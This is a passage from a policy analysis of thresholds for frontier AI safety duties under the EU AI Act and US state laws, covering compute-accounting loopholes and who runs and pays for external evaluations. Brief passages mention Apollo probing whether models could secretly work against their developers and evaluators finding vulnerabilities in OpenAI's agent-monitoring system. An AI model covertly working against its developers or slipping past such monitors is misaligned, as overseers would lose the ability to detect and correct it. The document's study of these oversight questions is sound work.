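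These numbers are not directly comparable, because one developer can release many models. Fifteen developers with 20 models each would account for 300. But the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is clearly rising. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted around 20 at the end of 2024. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

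Training a model that reaches the threshold has also become affordable. If a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, the estimate cited in the section on costs, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly $7 million, which many start-ups can raise.

According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), in October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. That is at least twice as many as the chairs had in mind, but some of these companies may have only the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

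Suppose 300 models exceed the threshold and only 15 of them match the most advanced. The presumption would then be wrong for the other 285, or 95% of the models it covers. Their developers would have to put them through unnecessary tests or dispute the presumption with the Commission, and officials would have less time for the 15 models it correctly covers.

The chairs proposed that the Commission raise the threshold, give developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on capability, and announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Raising the threshold is not entirely optional, because Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

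LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays a report on an internal note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and reports that work on the criteria for systemic risk was put off. In April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. No change had been reported by December 2026, so the threshold appears to have remained at 10²⁵ FLOP.

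Raising the EU's compute threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would match California's and exempt many models that are well behind the frontier. But an efficient, dangerous model could also more easily stay below the threshold. That risk would be more acceptable if the Commission were ready to designate such models quickly.

### Loopholes in counting compute

A threshold also gives developers a reason to keep the official count low. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute used for R1.

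Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, keeps it in-house, and uses it to train a student model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student is far below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if only its own training counts, but the total is 2.2 × 10²⁵ if the teacher's training counts too. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended a method that leaves out the teacher's training compute. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines included it.

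Abandoned training runs raise a similar problem. A developer might train three versions of a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and release the best one. The total is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only the released version counts and 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if all three do. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute used on the project, including compute used to produce training data, because any narrower rule would give developers a reason to shift work into categories that aren't counted.

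Pistillo and Villalobos describe other ways to get more capability from less training compute:

- **Fine-tuning:** the developer continues training a finished model on specialised data. They find that this raises general performance by about 2% once it uses 14.4% of the original compute, and recommend that US rules count it above 15%.
- **Reuse:** the developer uses an existing model to train a new one, through distillation or related methods. This can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about 10.
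- **Expansion:** the developer enlarges a trained model and continues training, which saves 20% to 76%.
- **Test-time compute:** the developer lets the model use 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount, which can make up for a roughly hundredfold cut in training compute.

The 15% rule for fine-tuning would change little. Fine-tuning that adds 15% to a model's original compute can push it over the threshold only if the model had already reached 87% of the threshold. The rule also relies on general performance, but Pistillo and Villalobos show that fine-tuning can have a much larger effect on narrow tasks. A modest amount of training on hacking could matter more for safety than its share of the compute suggests.

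Test-time compute is the most serious gap. On these estimates, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, could use extra test-time compute to perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁶, ten times the threshold. This fits results from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which larger token budgets greatly improved scores on cyber tasks. However, Pistillo and Villalobos caution that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, and that test-time compute can substitute for training compute only within limits.

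One recommendation is to include test-time compute in the threshold for coverage. That would be difficult because users often decide how much compute to use, long after training. It would be simpler to test the model with a large amount of compute than to guess how much its users will choose.

### Closing the loopholes without penalising safety

Some compute should probably not count toward the threshold. Casper and colleagues would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or testing for threats to national security. Otherwise, a developer just below the threshold could stay there by testing less. But the exclusion would give developers a reason to label ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would have to justify each exclusion in a report that auditors could check.

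They would also exclude models and data that anyone can already get for free. But they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released openly within about six months before the project began. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again, and leave most of the project's compute uncounted.

Separate thresholds for money and compute would make the count harder to manipulate. A developer can reduce its compute by paying people to write data instead of generating it with a model, or reduce its spending by doing the reverse. Casper and colleagues recommend that exceeding either threshold should be enough. The vetoed SB 1047 instead covered a new model only if training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either figure.

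SB 1047 had a useful rule for people who build on an existing model. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning towards its compute threshold.

These accounting rules would themselves be a burden. Casper and colleagues want developers to submit itemised reports and regulators to revise their standards regularly, for example every three or six months. That may be too often, because a training run can take months and a developer needs to know before starting one whether the model will be covered. Regulators could revise the standards twice a year but apply each revision only to training runs that begin afterwards.

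### Measured capability

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests, such as finding serious flaws in software. This type of threshold is the most closely related to misuse risk, and it applies regardless of how much compute the developer used. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds based on risk evaluations promising for this reason. Outsiders with access to the model can also repeat the tests.

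However, by the time a developer can test a finished model, it is too late to require precautions during training. Using evaluations to decide who has to run evaluations is also circular. A regulator can avoid this circularity by first screening a wide group of models, as in Vanschoren's two-tier proposal.

A developer can keep its model below this threshold by making little effort to get a high score. If developers also decide whether they are covered, many may conclude that they are not. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on an earlier New York AI law that left this decision to companies, few of which reported anything. A capability threshold therefore needs either outside checks or evidence that the developer made a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

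It also needs a test that people trust. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can measure that reliably. AI testers have no comparable test, as the faulty and outdated benchmarks in earlier sections show.

An early draft of SB 1047 combined compute and capability. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute in 2024. This would have kept the rule effective as training methods became more efficient. But developers would have had to predict the performance of a model they had not yet trained, and legislators dropped this test from the final bill.

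### Revenue and spending

Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep audited accounts. It is a good measure of whether a developer can afford an eight-week laboratory trial but is little help in judging whether the trial is needed.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic company-level thresholds for AI. Small companies can build very influential models, as DeepSeek has shown, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were relatively small by some measures, such as headcount. A threshold based only on company size would also include large firms in other industries that are just trying out AI.

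The main duties in the state laws apply only to companies that meet both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales is not covered unless it also trains a frontier model. But a small company with a very capable model is also exempt from the main duties.

A revenue threshold would miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell. A spending threshold would cover it before it earned any money. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs worked this way. But the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, so a spending threshold would need frequent updates, just like one based on compute.

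A revenue threshold can also take effect too late. A company that first earns more than $500 million in 2027 would become a large frontier developer under SB 53 only in 2028, although it might have released its most dangerous model in early 2027. A company could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting its business into several companies, but SB 53 limits this by counting affiliates' revenue. It is harder to address developers that keep their revenue low by giving their models away, which may increase the risk.

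### Reach

Reach measures how many people or businesses depend on a model. The EU already uses reach in the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reach suits risks that grow with use, such as large-scale manipulation or a fault that disrupts thousands of businesses at once.

The number of users is a poor guide to rare but catastrophic misuse. A model that can help design a biological weapon may be dangerous even with 50 users, and a translation model with 50 million may pose no systemic risk. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that the type of use matters. A model that helps decide who gets a job or a home can have a large impact without being especially popular.

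A regulator can measure reach only after release. Even then, the number of registered business users depends on what counts as a user. A bank with 100,000 employees may have a single account, while 10,000 self-employed translators would be enough to reach the threshold in Annex XIII. A developer could also sell through a reseller, which would hold the accounts. When people can download a model and run it themselves, the developer may not know how many do.

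### Regulating companies instead of models

All these measures can be used to select either models or companies. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility of regulating developers or whole model families, because two versions may differ only by a little fine-tuning and separate tests could be redundant.

Three other arguments support this approach. Companies take some of the most important precautions, such as sealed test environments and protection against theft, for all their models together. Dangers can also arise before a model is on the market, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. And a company that releases a new version every month would not have to check each time whether the duties apply.

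However, the regulator would still need a threshold for choosing the companies, with the same problems as before. Evaluations also have to test individual models. A company's good record does not show whether its next model can exploit software flaws, and a company may sell a dozen harmless models alongside a dangerous one.

The Code and SB 53 both combine company-level and model-level regulation. Under the Code, a developer has one safety framework for the company but assesses each model that poses systemic risk. This seems sensible, because the framework describes processes that change little between releases. Company-level regulation would be more useful for deciding which developers must have such processes than which tests a particular model needs.

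### Relief for small firms

Under the Code's recitals, small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps should be able to comply in simplified ways where proportionate. For instance, they may be exempt from some reporting commitments, though they can still choose to report. EU law defines small and medium-sized enterprises as those with fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets.

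This relief applies more to paperwork than to testing. The recital does not exempt developers from evaluating a model, and the Act's compute threshold applies to companies of any size. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise simplifies documentation for small firms and small mid-caps.

Reports to the AI Office are useful, but they are a reasonable place to make savings because a missing report does less harm than a missed danger. However, the phrase "as proportionate" leaves a small firm unsure of what it can skip. If it has to pay a lawyer to find out, the advice may cost nearly as much as the relief saves. The AI Office could help by publishing a short list of the reports it does not expect from small developers.

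### Do safety duties protect large companies?

Critics of regulation often argue that large AI companies support safety duties to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, came close to saying this in September 2026. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that others could see this as "moat digging". He was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had asked for a narrow exemption so that the leading companies could coordinate on safety standards.

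Ferguson's objection is strongest against coordination among competitors, who might agree on standards that only they can meet. It applies less clearly to a public rule that requires testing. But testing duties can also favour large companies, because much of the cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. The Code's rules on reusing earlier assessments also help companies that already have a tested model.

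The burden of compliance depends on the threshold. In California, a developer takes on the main duties only once its revenue exceeds $500 million. The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million for compliance is about 0.3% of that, though the estimate leaves out delay. That is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. In Europe, a start-up with €10 million in revenue could cross the compute threshold, and even €1 million in compliance costs would take a tenth of its revenue. The critics therefore have a better case against the EU's ageing threshold than against the state laws.

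A company's motives for supporting a rule don't determine whether the rule is good. A large developer may support a test because it hurts competitors, and the test may still reveal a serious danger. A more useful question is whether the rule burdens new companies more than their models' risks justify. Requiring every developer above 10²⁵ FLOP to run the same tests as the market leader would do that. It would be much better to let developers well behind the frontier stop after a good screening evaluation.

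### A small developer with a powerful open model

Exempting developers with low revenue is the simplest way to avoid protecting large companies, but it works badly for open-weight models, because a small company can release a model that anyone can download and run. A hypothetical company with 60 employees and €15 million in revenue could use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model nearly as capable as the best closed ones, partly by distilling a free open model. If it published the weights, thousands of companies could copy the model.

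| Test | Is the developer covered? |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | no |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California, New York) | no |
| $500 million in revenue | no |
| 10,000 registered business users | unclear, since people can download the model without registering |
| Measured capability | yes, if someone tests the model |

Better accounting of compute would not necessarily help. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train a teacher model, but not if the teacher was a free model released by someone else. In Europe, the student model would then come under the systemic-risk rules only if the Commission designated it. As Arab 48 points out, an open licence would not exempt it from those rules.

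But designation would probably come too late. The Commission would have to notice the model, gather evidence and reach a decision, while people kept downloading copies that nobody can take back. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in regulation.

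The gap matters because open models trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. If that lag held for hacking, an ability that first appeared in a closed model in April would be in a model anyone could download in August. The lag could be longer or shorter for a particular ability, so a regulator should not assume four months for every danger.

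The lag also weakens the chairs' proposal that the Commission enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. An open model that is four months behind might then be exempt because better models exist, even though it could be the first model with that ability whose safeguards can be removed by anyone who downloads it. It would be more suitable to compare a new open model with the best open model already available. If the new one is no more capable, it adds little risk and needs little testing.

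A short delay between closed and open models gives regulators some warning. If tests in April show that the best closed model can carry out a serious cyberattack, regulators know to look for the same ability in open models over the summer. They could then ask anyone about to publish a highly capable model to run a short cyber test first, even if the model is below the usual compute threshold.

A lower compute threshold for open releases, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, could determine which developers have to run that test. In the previous section's example, a screening evaluation cost €20,000 and a full test €500,000. The screen would cost this company 0.13% of its yearly revenue, and the full test 3.3%. Requiring the screen from every developer above the threshold would be a modest burden, and only those with worrying results would have to run the full test.

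The proposal has drawbacks. Open models let researchers study AI and help small companies compete, and some developers might stop publishing them if they had to test first. A developer outside Europe might also ignore the duty to test. The maximum fine of €15 million would equal this company's entire revenue, but the Commission would struggle to collect it from a company with no business in the EU, and people would already have the model by the time it tried.

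Exempting a company entirely because it is small would be hard to defend, since its size does not make its model any safer. Its size is a good reason to cut its paperwork and offer help with the tests.

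## Who should run the tests, and who should pay

A small developer that can't afford a serious test may still get one if someone else runs it or pays for it. Large developers can afford their own tests, but they profit from reassuring results, which is the main reason to bring in outside testers.

An external evaluator has less reason than the developer to stop as soon as the results look good. It may also have expertise that the developer lacks, such as experience in a virology laboratory. When one organisation tests several companies' models with the same tasks and tools, its results are easier to compare than the companies' own. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that outsiders with enough time and information can correct results that overstate a danger, which helps the developer.

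External testing requires the developer to give outsiders access to its unreleased model, share confidential information and wait for the results. If the developer restricts the access, information or time it gives evaluators, they can find less.

### Degrees of access

Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer. This costs the developer almost nothing, but safeguards may hide what the model can do, usage limits keep the samples small, and the public is already exposed to any danger the tests find.

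Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for testing before release, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model with information about it. The table also includes ordinary use and staff-level access, which are not part of their scheme.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What this can reveal | Main burden on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | the released model with its safeguards | what customers can do | almost none |
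| AL1 (black-box) | the model's answers, sometimes its written reasoning or a version without safeguards; basic facts about the model | obvious dangers | staff time, some delay |
| AL2 (grey-box) | limited views of the model's internal state; fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; the developer's test methods | abilities that prompts alone may miss | the evaluator could work out parts of the design |
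| AL3 (white-box) | the full internal state; control over fine-tuning; complete internal test reports | hidden abilities and tendencies | the highest risk of leaks about the model |
| Staff-level | internal tools, documents and conversations with employees | how the company trains, monitors and uses its models | exposure of much of the company's work |

The same data can be both informative and intrusive. With AL2 access, an evaluator can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the answer is short and the evaluator knows what to look for, a single attempt with log-probabilities can be enough to measure how likely that answer is. But log-probabilities can also reveal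 the model's size and parts of its architecture, which the developer may want to hide from competitors.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. This applies proportionality sensibly. They also match the levels to three standards in the Code, with AL3 going beyond the current "state of the art". The match is imperfect, because they place access to a model's activations and gradients in AL3, while the Code already lists it among the things evaluators should get "as appropriate".

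The developer can limit the risk of leaks by keeping the model on its own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts. Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already invite outside testers voluntarily. This is weak evidence for wider access, because the companies mostly chose to give only shallow access.

Time is the other constraint. According to Charnock and colleagues, the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, well short of the Code's guideline of 20 business days. Giving evaluators four weeks instead of one could delay a release by 21 days. At the same daily profit, this would cost 1.5 times as much as the two-week delay in the section on costs.

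Starting the tests earlier avoids delaying the release, but the developer may change the model before then. The developer could give evaluators a nearly finished version four weeks before release and let them repeat the most important tests on the final version.

### The Code's rule on external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code requires independent external evaluations in addition to the developer's own. The developer appoints the evaluators. They must have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, protect their own systems, and agree to keep any commercial secrets they need to access confidential.

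The developer must give the testers adequate access, information, time and other resources. It also may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their express permission. A developer that saw the prompts could train the model to do well on them.

The developer doesn't need external evaluators for a risk in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer can already rely on, as explained in the section on staged testing. The second is when the developer fails to find anyone qualified, provided it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

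The second exemption is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer could make the search fail by offering low pay, poor access or an impossible timetable. The AI Office could guard against this by asking for the terms of the call and candidates' reasons for declining.

Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" to help them comply with Appendix 3.5 of the Code. A small firm can ask for an evaluator, computing power or money, but the Code doesn't entitle it to any of them.

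### Who pays for other kinds of outside testing

The main alternatives differ in who pays and who picks the tester.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | taxpayers | the government, though the developer may decide whether to give access | testing some leading models |
| Illinois audit | presumably the developer | presumably the developer | begins in 2028 |
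| White House accord | unsettled | the company | six companies have signed |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits in its planned pilots would use their own funds | the company | work under way at Anthropic; OpenAI has signed four agreements |

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models at public expense. The US Center worked with Anthropic on the biological risks of Claude Opus 4.6, and the UK institute was one of the evaluators that had little time with Sonnet 4.5. Publicly funded testers don't depend on the developer's money, but they still need its cooperation. The UK institute has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the Code's drafting pointed out in July 2025.

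The AI Office has the opposite problem. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to models, but it needs people who can test them. The chairs wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They held up the UK institute as an example because it approached specialists directly, paid them well above normal government rates and hired them quickly. With staff like the UK institute's, the Commission could run many tests itself.

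The Illinois audit will be narrower, because it will check whether a company followed its own safety framework. An auditor may find full compliance with a framework that requires too little. The delay until 2028 at least leaves time to address NetChoice's complaint that nobody had certified any auditors. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, concludes that California also needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

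Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. President Trump used it to encourage companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. In October it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what they would be allowed to see and who they would report to.

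### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring external evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators would work much like employees, so they could examine how a company trains and monitors a model as well as what the finished model can do.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI said it had fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything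 it removed.

METR got better terms from Anthropic in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR's researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove certain information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

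Only METR has this top level of access. Evaluators on Anthropic's middle level see less but can publish without permission. On the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A favourable review from that level is weaker evidence for the public, because Anthropic could have withheld an unfavourable one.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. The objection is strong because Accenture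 could lose much more than an evaluation contract if it upset Anthropic, and the public can't easily tell whether that affects its conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. The Future Society assumed that an outside expert costs $3,000 a day. At that rate, six people working 80 days would cost $1.44 million, which OpenAI can afford but is a large sum for a nonprofit.

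In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

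Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. Formosa Deportiva reports that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

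METR's work at Anthropic shows what deep access can reveal. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). The estimate draws partly on unreleased models, and someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not generally sped up. But Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow progress down, so readers can't check an important part of the reasoning.

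Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). If the six examined a random tenth of Anthropic's internal safety reviews, they would have a 96% chance of finding a mistake that appears in 30 reviews, but only a 10% chance of finding one that appears in a single review. A small team can therefore find widespread mistakes, but if it finds none, a regulator should not treat that as proof that nothing is wrong.

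### When the duty falls on another company

A law could also give safety duties to the firms that adapt a general-purpose model for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. These firms know their customers and the likely mistakes. But a rule aimed only at them could make the final product less safe, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a mathematical study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

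In the study, a developer first decides how much to invest in its model's safety and performance. A second firm adapts the model and can improve both. The firms share the revenue, which rises with safety and performance, and each pays for its own investment. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both. If either firm withdraws, neither earns anything.

An earlier version by Laufer and colleagues includes a simpler case with safety alone. If revenue equals the final level of safety and the firms split it equally, then:

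developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (developer's investment)²

adapting firm's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety it adds)²

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the adapting firm only | Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the adapting firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's investment | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the adapting firm | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
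| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Adapting firm's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each firm invests 0.25 in safety, because investing more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If the adapting firm must bring total safety to 0.49, the developer can stop investing and leave the other firm to make the whole investment. The adapting firm accepts because a tiny profit is better than none. With these formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by up to a quarter, while a somewhat higher minimum increases it.

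When the rule covers both firms, safety doubles and both earn more. They could have made the same investments without a rule, but each would have gained by cutting its own share of the work. With the rule, each firm knows the other will contribute.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule on the adapting firm can backfire whenever both firms would otherwise have invested in safety and performance. A rule is weak if its minimum is no higher than the level the firms would have reached without it. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the investment, as in the example. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

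The result depends on the adapting firm being able to do the work the developer leaves undone. That is plausible for errors in medical summaries but much less so for dangerous abilities in the underlying model, which a small software company could hardly test for. The study also assumes that revenue rises with safety. Hospitals may pay more for accurate summaries, but few customers will pay for a lower risk of a pandemic. If the market gives companies no reason to invest in preventing a risk, they already invest nothing, so a weak rule can't reduce their investment.

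The proof covers one developer and one adapting firm, so it leaves out competition. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety, which is the hard part in practice. Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether audits, liability or taxes would work best.

EU law already places the systemic-risk duties on the developer of the general-purpose model, so the study mostly supports the current arrangement. The study is also a good reason to be wary of easing the burden on developers by moving their tests to the firms that use their models.

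### Public money and pooled tests

Public funding reduces what a developer spends on a test, but not the delay or the intrusion. It would do little for the largest developers, whose main burden is probably delay. It could greatly help a company like the one in the previous section, which had €15 million in revenue and faced a full test costing €500,000.

Legislators could charge large developers a levy, so that taxpayers don't cover the whole cost, and let a public body assign the evaluators. A levy of 0.1% on revenue above $500 million would cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue $19.5 million a year, while developers below the threshold would pay nothing. If dollars and euros are treated as equal, that payment would cover 39 full tests at €500,000 each. The company being tested would also no longer decide whether the evaluator got its next contract. This seems much better than having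 developers hire their own evaluators, but it would need new legislation.

Developers can also save money by pooling parts of their tests, and the Code's recitals encourage them to share methods and infrastructure. If ten developers shared the 20 secret software flaws from the section on costs, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 and lose no information, as long as nobody leaked the flaws or trained a model on them.

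But pooling everything would lose information. If two evaluators use different methods that each detect 60% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent, together they detect 84%, whereas two evaluators who run the same test in the same way may still detect only 60%. Evaluators should therefore share test environments and the results of human experts, but keep trying different ways to get the model to show its full ability.

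A single public institute could also become a bottleneck. If an evaluation takes one team 20 working days, the team can complete about 12 a year. Three developers that each released eight models a year, roughly Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2026, would keep two teams busy all year testing for one kind of risk. More money would not quickly produce more specialists, because the institute would have to recruit many of them from the companies and nonprofits that already run tests.

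A government tester is not fully independent either, because a government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, or may be one of their customers. Publishing the methods and results, apart from dangerous details, and letting a second evaluator repeat some of the tests would both make favouritism easier to spot.

The AI Office could start small by offering to pay for an external cyber evaluation whenever a small developer's screening test gives a worrying result. This wouldn't need a new law, since Appendix 3.5 already allows the Office to support small firms. The developer would then have less reason to hope that the test finds nothing.
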